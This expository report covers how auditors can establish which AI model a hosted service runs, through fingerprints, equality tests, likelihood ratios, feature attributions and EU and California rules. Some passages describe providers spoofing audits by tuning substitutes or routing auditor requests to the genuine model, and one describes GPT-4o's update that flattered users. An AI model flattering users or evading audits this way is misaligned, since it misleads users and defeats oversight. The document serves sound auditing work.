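# Interpretability outputs as evidence of which AI model is deployed

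## Why an audit must establish which model is running

Most people who use a large AI model reach it over the internet. They send a request to a company's service under a public name such as "gpt-4o" and get an answer, but they never see the file or the machine that produced it. The company's statement that a particular version of a particular model is answering is an identity claim. Auditors and regulators depend on such claims because their findings about the system they examined apply to the public service only if the two are the same. Evidence about whether they are the same can come from explanations of why a model gave an output, fingerprints (measured patterns in its answers or internal states), and signatures (mathematical properties that follow from the numbers inside the model).

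Suppose a developer lets an outside auditor test how a new model responds to dangerous requests some weeks before launch. Six months after the launch, a regulator asks whether the findings hold for the service the public is using now. To answer, the auditor must establish whether the service runs the claimed model (the one the provider says it is running) or a substitute (a different model or an altered version under the same name). Substitutes can arise without fraud, since a provider that updates its model every few weeks and keeps the name routinely produces them.

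An auditor of conventional software, such as firmware, can identify the audited version by citing its hash, a short string computed from the file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so anyone can check later whether a device runs that version. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that hosted AI services have nothing equivalent. A model's public name determines which service receives a request, but not what is running there.

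### From weights to answers

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities:

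p(i) = exp(ℓ(i)/T) / Σ exp(ℓ(j)/T)

Here ℓ(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Logprobs are the logarithms of the probabilities. Sampling picks one token from this distribution using a random number generator, whose starting value is the seed. At temperature 0 the software takes the most likely token, which engineers call greedy sampling. The software then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation.

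Developers often alter a model after its main training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes its weights. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 8 instead of 16, which saves memory but introduces small rounding errors.

The weights are one part of the system a user interacts with. Providers also put a system prompt (standing instructions) ahead of the user's text, attach search tools and safety filters, choose the sampling settings, and run everything on particular software and hardware. Together, these parts make up the configuration, and a provider can change any one of them without changing the others.

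### Four meanings of "the same model"

Two systems can be the same model in four senses. They can have identical weights, which anyone with both files can check by comparing hashes. They can have identical configurations, a stricter condition because the system prompt, filters, settings and machinery must match as well. They can share a lineage, meaning that one model descends from the other's weights, for example by fine-tuning. Or they can behave indistinguishably, whatever is inside. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) states this last condition as a hypothesis to test: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x that the auditor might draw. P_spec is the probability that the claimed model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual is the probability that the service does.

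Suppose a provider takes the claimed model, fine-tunes it lightly on customer-service conversations, quantizes the result to 8 bits and serves it under the old name. The weights and configuration both differ from the original's, and a hash of the weights would reveal the change. But the copy is descended from the claimed model, and a company suing over stolen weights would call it the same model. Whether it behaves the same is harder to judge, because the answer depends on the test. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to separate the answers of four models from the answers of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training samples per version, and accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Earlier classifiers of the same type, which they cite, had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. The 8-bit experiments tested quantization alone. Fine-tuning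 could change the answers about refunds and leave most others as they were, in which case an auditor who never asked about refunds would find no difference.

Conversely, models with identical weights can behave differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the most likely tokens from being selected, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the response. A hash of the weights would not have revealed the bug, because it was in the software that ran them.

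What an audit must identify depends on the finding. If an auditor has measured how often a service refuses dangerous requests, a new system prompt or filter can invalidate the result, so the audit must identify the whole configuration. A finding that a model has memorised someone's medical records is about the weights, and it may well also hold for models derived from them.

### Why identical weights can give different outputs

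An audit could send the same prompt to the service and to a reference copy (a trusted copy of the claimed model, or a trusted record of its behaviour) and compare the answers word for word. A mismatch would not prove that the models differ, because an unchanged system can give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy sampling, which has no deliberate randomness.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes.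 A user's logits therefore shift very slightly as traffic changes the batch size. When two tokens are almost tied, this shift can decide which one is chosen, and the answers may differ from that token on.

To measure the effect, the company's researchers asked one open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the underlying operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slows the server. In a trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 seconds with the standard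 software.

That result holds for fixed hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues note that real services mix different types of graphics processor and versions of software, which perform arithmetic in different orders. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, other requests in the batch can also affect which parts handle it. The researchers therefore expect checks on ordinary services to remain statistical. A single mismatched answer is almost no evidence of a substitute until the auditor knows how much answers vary among genuine copies of the claimed model.

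### Findings that hold on to their system

Ristea and Mavroudis formalize the auditor's problem. They define a resolution as a rule that maps each identifier, such as a model name, either to one configuration or to nothing. An identifier's resolution is stable over a context (a period, a region, a set of users) if the identifier leads to the same configuration every time anyone uses it within that context. A security claim is *bound* if the identifier it relies on has a stable resolution over the whole context in which people mean to use the claim. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*, and no later party can determine which system it was about.

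On this account, "model M refuses requests for malware" asserts both that some configuration was tested and refused, and that people who use the name M will reach that configuration. An unbound claim can be true of the system the auditor examined and still be useless to a regulator who asks about today's service. This failure is easy to miss because the testing itself contains no mistake.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce this, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In under a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new model, and the new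 model with revised instructions. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and "didn't proactively announce it". It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. A researcher who measured flattery on the Wednesday before the rollout and again on the Saturday after it would have compared two different models with the same name.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe three uses of a finding that require it to be tied to a specific system: replication, lasting certification, and equivalence between hosts. Without that link, a second team that fails to reproduce a published result cannot tell whether the result was wrong, its own method differed, or the provider changed the system in between. A regulator cannot tell from the name alone whether a system is still the one that passed, so the auditor has to repeat the tests on a fixed schedule or treat every later interaction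 as one with an uncertified system. Microsoft's Azure cloud offers OpenAI's models, and many firms host models whose weights are public, so a customer of one host may want to rely on tests that someone ran at another. But the customer's host may have quantized the model, removed its safeguards, or quietly substituted a cheaper model, as some resellers do.

They also consider a hostile provider, who changes the configuration and tunes the new one to give the old answers to questions an auditor is likely to ask. Their main argument does not depend on a hostile provider, because ordinary maintenance, staged rollouts and regional variants are enough to make it unclear whether a finding applies to the model that is running.

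### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

OpenAI's programming interface (API) returned a field called system_fingerprint with each answer. The company described it as identifying the backend configuration and advised developers to treat a change in its value as a sign that the backend had changed. Despite its name, the field is a label that OpenAI supplies, not a measurement of the model's behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it could serve as a stable reference.

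Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, researchers collected 69,600 values, 11,600 for each of six model names. Four of the names included a date, which developers and auditors commonly take to mean a frozen version. They sent the requests in runs of 100 with the same prompt, the same seed and temperature 0, from one American account and one IP address, so that only OpenAI's side could vary.

| Model name requested | Distinct values | Share of the commonest value |
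|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Every model name returned at least 37 different values, and no value made up as much as a fifth of the answers for any name. An auditor who recorded the value on the day of the test would usually have seen a different one on the next request, so the field can't serve as a reference for audit findings.

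Finding many values of OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field under one dated model name is not evidence that OpenAI changed that model's weights. OpenAI has never published what determines the value. If it depends partly on the software build, processor type or data centre, one set of weights running on a large fleet of machines could produce dozens of values. That is a far more ordinary explanation than OpenAI serving dozens of sets of weights under one dated name. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded the values but did not test whether answers differed between them. Their data suggest that the field tracks the model to some degree. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 values with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the version OpenAI's documentation says it pointed to, while the May and November 2024 versions shared no values with any other name. Even a constant value would have proved little, because the provider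 sets it. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API.

### What an auditor can see

Without a reliable label, the auditor has to work from whatever other information the provider exposes. This always includes text, and some services also return logprobs, which carry much more information per request because they show how probable the rejected tokens were. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned logprobs for the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, Together.ai and Cohere for a single token, and Anthropic and Mistral for none. Providers can also withdraw access. Several large providers removed or restricted a setting that let users favour chosen tokens after researchers showed how to use it to reconstruct a model's full set of logits.

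A service may also supply explanations. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and a reasoning summary describes in words how the model arrived at its answer. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and logits, and an auditor normally gets them only by agreement with the provider. An auditor who obtains the weights can hash them and run them on trusted machines.

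Even if a provider hands over a model file for inspection, it may serve the public a different one. Logprobs, explanations and activations also reach the auditor through software that the provider controls. To confirm which model is deployed, an auditor needs either access to the serving hardware or attestation, which is a signed record, produced by protected hardware, of the software and weights it has loaded.

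### What the law requires when a model changes

Under Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act, a system in a high-risk use, such as biometric identification, must undergo a new conformity assessment (the Act's check that a system meets its requirements) after any "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance and so make the system a new one. Under the Act, being the same system is therefore closer to having an identical configuration than to having identical weights. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, however, providers carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body.

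These rules are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

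Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them by standardised methods, including documented adversarial testing, under Article 55 as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office may evaluate such models independently, appoint outside experts, and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. A draft of the procedural rules also covered model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The 2026 amendments added powers over certain complete AI systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office may order access to these systems and explanations of them, require operators to keep data, and appoint independent auditors.

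California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, according to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The act requires a published justification only for material changes to this framework, although Ristea and Mavroudis read it as requiring developers to justify substantial modifications. Its definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for evaluation, so an auditor may finish testing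 a model before any report on it is due. The act does not require the developer to show that the model it releases is the one the auditor tested.

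## What makes an observation evidence of model identity

Suppose an auditor sends test prompts to a service and the answers match those of the reference copy. The strength of this evidence depends on how probable a match is if the claimed model is running, and how probable it is if a substitute is. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(observation | claimed model) / P(observation | substitute)

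The vertical bar means "given". An observation supports the identity claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is not evidence either way, however close the match looks.

Forensic scientists use the same ratio, for instance to judge whether two cartridge cases came from the same gun. The Netherlands Forensic Institute has worked this way since 2010, according to its *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015). *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* criticises flat verdicts such as "identification" and "exclusion", because they treat a probability as exactly 1 or 0. An auditor who reports only that a service is or isn't the claimed model makes the same mistake.

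To get from the ratio to a conclusion, the auditor also needs prior odds, meaning the odds before the test that the claimed model is running:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

The ratio does not depend on how common substitution is. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* points out the same property in its own field. An auditor can therefore use the same ratio for a large cloud company and an unknown reseller, starting from different odds for each, as long as the same substitutes are plausible for both.

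### Stability and difference

For a match to be strong evidence, the top of the fraction must be close to 1 and the bottom close to 0. This requires the observation to be stable, meaning the claimed model keeps producing it after legitimate changes such as new processors or a different temperature, and it requires that plausible substitutes rarely produce it. The answer to "What is the capital of France?" is very stable, but nearly every model gives it. Comparing long answers word for word would separate most models, but it would also reject honest providers, because an unchanged model's answers vary.

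Even in a careful design, a fingerprint that distinguishes between models can also change when one model's settings change. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a fingerprint moves when only the sampling settings change. Across 41 models, on a distance scale from 0 to 1, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's fingerprint by 0.975 on average, while different models from the same family were 0.943 apart on average. If an auditor has recorded the claimed model at only one temperature, an honest service running at another could easily be further from that record than a sibling model is. *DISTDNA* addressed this by recording each model at several settings and using the nearest record.

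How strongly an observation supports the claimed model depends on which substitute it is being compared with. Text classifiers like those Cai and colleagues trained have a likelihood ratio of about 1 when the substitute is an 8-bit version of the claimed model, but they can give strong evidence against an unrelated model.

### A worked example

Suppose the claimed model passes a test 99% of the time and a substitute passes it 5% of the time. The test then rejects a provider serving the claimed model 1% of the time (its false alarm rate) and a provider serving the substitute 95% of the time (its detection rate). The auditor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the provider is honest. Now suppose the provider has adapted the substitute to pass 90% of the time.

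| Substitute's pass rate | Result | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the provider is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pass | 0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8 | about 178 to 1 |
| 5% | Fail | 0.01 / 0.95 ≈ 0.0105 | about 1 to 10.6 |
| 90% | Pass | 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 | about 9.9 to 1 |
| 90% | Fail | 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1 | about 1 to 1.1 |

The same passing result on the same test provides almost no evidence against the adapted substitute. An auditor who does not know which substitute to expect has to average their pass rates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks the two are equally likely, a substitute passes 47.5% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a pass is about 2.1, and the odds rise only to about 19 to 1.

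### Why a match and a mismatch are not symmetrical

If f is the false alarm rate and d is the detection rate, the likelihood ratio is (1 − f)/(1 − d) for a pass and f/d for a failure. When f is small, the value of a pass depends almost entirely on 1 − d, the share of substitutes that pass the test. A dishonest provider can work to increase that share, but has no reason to make a substitute fail. In the table, a failure still shifts the odds tenfold after the adaptation, while a pass barely moves them.

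A provider can also fail a test because of an honest change. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that system prompts added by providers can distort text enough that tests wrongly flag honest providers for substitution. Suppose such a prompt raises the false alarm rate in the example from 1% to 50%. The provider is still probably honest after a failure, because the ratio is then 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and the odds of honesty fall only from 9 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1.

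*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) uses token counts to test possible identities for Ox Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. Services usually report how many tokens a prompt contained. If two services split text into tokens in the same way and each adds a fixed hidden prompt, their counts should differ by the same number for every request. A difference that varies rules out that combination, unless someone has altered the counts, but a constant difference proves much less. On short prompts, three unrelated models differed from Ox Alpha by a constant or nearly constant amount, and the differences clearly varied only when Xi tried more and longer prompts. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 kept a constant difference of 75 tokens throughout, but Ox Alpha was neither. Its developer revealed it as GLM-5.3-Flash, which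 has a different architecture but splits text the same way.

### What an equality test can show

Many tests check for a substitution without specifying the substitute. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from a reference. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until the data contradict it, is that the two give every answer with the same probability on the chosen prompts. The test computes a distance between the samples. To find out how large that distance gets by chance, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recompute it each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the null hypothesis, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. The auditor chooses that rate in advance, but the chance of detecting a substitution depends on what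 the provider is running.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove identity, because the sample may be too small or the distance may not reflect the relevant difference. A distance based only on whether answers are correct would be zero for two models with equal accuracy. Gao and colleagues' preferred distance, which counts the positions where two answers agree, can also be zero for different distributions.

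The test's result also applies only to the prompts used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three resellers that offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without documenting where they got it. On competition mathematics, none of the three differed significantly from Google's own service in an equality test. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Google's service got 83.82% right and the resellers about 37%. The cause is unknown, but an auditor who had tested only mathematics would have passed all three.

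Exact equality is also too strict a definition of honest service, so some tests use a composite null hypothesis, which counts a provider as honest if its answers fit any of several acceptable configurations. Gao and colleagues accepted a model's published weights at full or 16-bit precision and rejected a service only if it differed from both. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test calibrated on 16 to 19 configurations for each setting, with different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties. Its threshold keeps false alarms at or below about 5% for every configuration. However, a wider definition of honesty makes substitutes harder to detect. When the researchers calibrated two earlier tests on the same configurations, neither could detect a provider that replaced 10% of its answers, given 200 requests.

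### Closed lists and unknown models

Another approach is to ask which of several known models best explains the answers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asks a service for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound", then uses the recorded answer patterns of 94 models to find the one that makes the full set of answers most probable. The method always returns one of those 94 names, so if the service runs a model that is not on the list, the method returns its nearest relative.

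Suppose the claimed model would give the observed answers with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, and every other model on the auditor's list would give them with probability 10⁻⁴⁵ or less. The answers then favor the claimed model over each alternative by a factor of at least 100,000. But if genuine copies of the claimed model typically produce answers with a probability around 10⁻²⁰, the most likely explanation is that the auditor never recorded the deployed model or configuration. Hu and colleagues' method identified the right model about 81% of the time among 115 candidates, but every model they queried was on the list, so that result is only weak evidence of how the method handles unlisted models.

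An open list allows the answer "none of these". Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, set a minimum quality of fit that 95% of samples from known models exceed. Below it, their method can still report a deviation but does not name the substitute. Xi likewise treats "cannot attribute" as a valid result. One service in Parikh's audit claimed to run DeepSeek V4 Flash, but its answers best matched Qwen 3.8 27B on the first day and Grok 4.5 four days later, and Parikh left the case unresolved. An identity audit can stop there because it has to establish only whether the claimed model is running, not which model replaced it.

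### Mixed routing

So far the provider has used either the claimed model or a substitute for every request. With mixed routing, it sends a fraction ε of requests to the substitute, and most of what the auditor sees still comes from the claimed model. Tests that pool all the answers quickly lose statistical power. Cai and colleagues found that an equality test did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit version of the model.

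The calculation is simplest if each check is decisive, meaning that the substitute always fails and the claimed model never does. If the auditor makes m random checks, the probability of catching at least one substituted answer is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ

If a provider substitutes 5% of requests (ε = 5%), 60 checks (m = 60) have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching it. Sixty passes in a row would have a likelihood ratio of about 22 against such a provider. If the provider substitutes only 1% of requests, the ratio would be about 1.8, and a 95% chance of catching it would take about 300 checks.

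Real checks are rarely decisive. Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that if a provider substitutes a share ε of its answers and a check detects a substituted answer with probability q, the auditor needs about ln(1/δ)/(εq) checks to keep the chance of missing the substitution below δ. If 60 checks are enough when q is 1, 120 are needed when q is 0.5. More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If genuine answers fail 1% of the time and the auditor accuses the provider after any failure, an honest provider will be wrongly accused in about 45% of 60-check audits. To keep that below 5%, genuine answers must fail less than about once in 1,200 checks. When the two models' answers overlap too much for that, the auditor has to compare failure rates instead, and the number of checks needed grows with 1/ε², so it quadruples when the substituted share halves.

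This assumes that a check is as likely to reach the substitute as any other request. If the provider can recognise the auditor's prompts or account and sends those requests to the claimed model, ε is zero for the audit, whatever it is for the public, and 6,000 checks are no more likely to detect the substitute than 60. The assumption can also fail without intent to deceive. A provider might use the substitute only at busy hours, or it might keep each user's session on one model, so that 60 requests in one session amount to a single check. The substitute's share of requests can also change over time. On the day of Parikh's audit, 4 of 10 ordinary requests to Llama 4 Maverick through OpenRouter went to a host that was running Google's Gemma 4. In answers Parikh had collected in July and September, Gemma's share was about 0.5%. Auditors therefore need to spread checks over time, accounts and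 regions, and use prompts that look like ordinary requests.

### Accident, carelessness and spoofing

What an auditor can measure depends on why the service deviates. After an accidental change, the service may still be running the claimed model's weights under a different configuration. Parikh found that one host of Kimi K2.5 gave answers matching the older Kimi K2. When he turned off step-by-step reasoning at other K2.5 hosts, the three that gave usable answers also matched K2. A changed setting is therefore a likely explanation, though he could not rule out that the first host was serving K2. An auditor with a reference copy of the model can measure the false alarm rate under many such settings, but not under settings nobody thought to include. Trials on live services help. *API-TAIL*'s false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, although they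 had to judge honesty from documentation and a short test of the settings.

In careless substitution, the provider runs another model and makes no effort to imitate the claimed one. The host running Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick fits this description: two of its model's three answers gave the name Gemma, and the billed token counts matched Gemma's. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release, so the evidence shows that the model was substituted but not whether anyone intended it. An auditor can measure the detection rate for careless substitution by running likely substitutes herself. She can also estimate how well the test detects unknown models by leaving each substitute out of the reference list in turn. In Zhang, Zhang and Qin's trial with 30% of requests substituted, this lowered detection from 85% to 78%.

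An auditor cannot reliably measure the detection rate for deliberate spoofing, because the provider can choose or adapt the substitute after learning how the test works. The auditor can still measure the false alarm rate, which depends only on the claimed model. An auditor can also build an imitation and see how often it passes, but a provider with more money or time may build a better one, so the result is only a lower bound on a spoofer's pass rate. If that rate is 100%, the likelihood ratio for a pass in the worked example falls to 0.99, and a pass is no evidence of honesty. To treat a pass as evidence against spoofing, the auditor needs a separate reason to think that imitation is infeasible or costs more than running the claimed model.

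## Feature attributions as evidence of which model is running

For a loan application, a feature attribution might show that income added 2 points to the applicant's credit score and length of employment added 1. Researchers developed attributions to help people understand and debug models. An auditor could also use them to check a claim about which model a service is running, by comparing the service's attributions with the reference copy's on the same inputs. How strongly a match supports the claim depends on how the method computes attributions.

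### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the model's score S changes as each feature of the input x changes:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

For a model with the score 2a + b, the gradient is (2, 1) at every input, because raising a by one unit adds 2 and raising b by one unit adds 1. Anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient for all features in one pass. An auditor who sees only scores can estimate it by changing one feature at a time, which takes d + 1 queries for d features. Two common variants need many gradients for each explanation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at randomly shifted copies of the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the input. It then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between the input and the baseline for that feature.

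LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the large model's behaviour around one input. The software makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words, and gets the large model's score for each. It then looks for the simple model e that minimises an expression found in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020):

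Σ π(z) (f(z) − e(z′))² + Ω(e), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f(z) is the large model's score for the altered copy z, and z′ records which features that copy kept. The weight π(z) shrinks as the distance D from the original input grows, so close copies count most, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The coefficients of e are the attribution. LIME needs one query per copy, and the auditor chooses the number of copies. Some versions, including the one in *Green LIME* (2025), multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, so the auditor has to use the same convention for both attributions being compared.

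SHAP divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. A feature's share is the average amount it adds when it joins a group of other features:

φⱼ = Σ [|T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

There are p features, and the sum runs over every group T that leaves out feature j. The value v(T) is the average prediction when the features in T keep their values and the others vary over a background dataset. The shares add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) calls this property efficiency. With 30 features there are 2³⁰ groups, about a billion, and each may need many predictions. Practical versions therefore sample the groups or use the structure of one type of model, such as decision trees.

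For a language model, the features are usually the tokens of the prompt, and the score is the logit or logprob of one possible next token. Leaving out each token of a 1,000-token prompt in turn takes 1,001 queries, including one for the full prompt. If a service returns only text, the auditor has to construct a score from that text.

### Why attributions might identify a model

Two models can compute the same output in different ways. For example, the models 2a + b and a + 2b both output 3 at the input (1, 1), but their gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the gradients can distinguish the models at that input when the prediction cannot. For these linear models, LIME's coefficients equal the gradients, and so do the SHAP values at (1, 1) if both features average zero in the background data.

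Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, make this argument using Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown number. They prove that observing a single artificial neuron's gradient gives at least four times as much information about its weight as observing its output. The proof uses a first-order approximation, assumes normally distributed inputs, and does not cover a whole network.

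A stronger result comes from Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, who proved that gradients can reveal an entire small network. Their network has d inputs and one layer of h hidden units:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Each hidden unit is a ReLU, whose output is zero on one side of a boundary and increases linearly on the other. The gradient is constant between boundaries. Crossing the boundary of unit i changes the gradient by exactly wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ, which gives that unit's weights up to a sign. The algorithm moves along a random line, narrows in on each point where the gradient changes, and records the change. It then uses 2h ordinary predictions to determine the signs.

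The algorithm recovers a network that computes the same function with probability at least 1 − δ, using on the order of h log(h/δ) queries. With predictions alone, it needs about d times as many, because it has to estimate each gradient one input dimension at a time. The proof requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than input dimensions.

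Milli and colleagues also trained copies of larger image classifiers to match the originals' predictions and gradients. The classifiers labelled images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

| Model being copied | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, MNIST | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10 | 1,000 |
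| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |

For two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy only about tenfold. SmoothGrad worked practically as well as raw gradients. Gradients reduce the number of queries because each one returns many numbers. A gradient for an MNIST image contains 784, one per pixel, so identifying the one-layer network takes 784 numbers with or without gradients. These experiments also judged success by similar accuracy on test images, and two classifiers can be equally accurate without being the same function.

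An auditor's task is easier than reconstructing a model because she already has a reference copy. A single gradient that clearly differs from the copy's gradient for the same input is enough to show a discrepancy, provided that the service computed it from the deployed model. But providers have a reason to refuse requests for gradients, since returning them could let users reconstruct the model.

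### Matching gradients do not prove identity

Comparing gradients cannot distinguish a model that computes the score 2a + b from one that computes 2a + b + 5, because both have the gradient (2, 1) at every input. If a bank approves loans with scores above 4, the first model rejects an applicant with a = 1 and b = 1, whose score is 3, while the second gives the same applicant a score of 8 and approves the loan.

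SHAP and LIME don't detect the added constant either. SHAP explains the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and the extra 5 raises both equally. LIME puts the 5 in the intercept of its linear model, outside the attribution. If the service explains a probability instead of a score, the constant does affect the gradient. With the usual logistic formula, the gradient at (1, 1) is about (0.090, 0.045) without the constant and (0.0007, 0.0003) with it. Both gradients point in the same direction, so software that rescales attributions before comparing them would remove the difference. The problem doesn't arise in Milli and colleagues' theorem because their networks have no constant terms, so the output is zero when the input is zero and the gradients determine it everywhere else.

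An auditor can catch the added constant by also comparing the scores. If two models' gradients matched at every input and their scores matched at one, the models would compute the same function. In practice, the auditor can check only some inputs, and a gradient describes the model only near the input where it was measured. Fine-tuning that affects only questions about refunds could leave the gradients for other prompts almost unchanged.

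Even a perfect match of this kind would not show that the weights are identical. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weight file but not the outputs or gradients.

When the auditor computes LIME, SHAP or estimated gradients herself from the service's scores, the attributions contain no information beyond those scores. For example, to explain 2a + b at (1, 1), LIME might query (1, 0) and get 2, where a + 2b would give 1. The auditor could therefore tell the two models apart before LIME fits anything. The attribution can help by summarising many noisy scores, but it can also discard a difference between models, as it does with the constant 5. Only gradients supplied by the provider, or computed from the weights, add a new kind of evidence.

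### Attributions that ignore the weights

For images, software usually displays attributions as a saliency map, a picture in which the most important pixels stand out. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. They randomised one of the classifiers, the widely used Inception v3, in 17 steps.

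Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through the network, didn't change even when all the weights were random. Neither did maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together. In another test, the researchers trained models on shuffled labels, so the models could only memorize individual examples. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit in an MNIST image.

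A feature attribution that does not depend on the model's weights cannot distinguish two models with the same architecture. It matches the reference copy's attribution as often for a substitute as for the claimed model, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The attribution may still depend on the architecture, in which case a mismatch could reveal a substitute with a different one.

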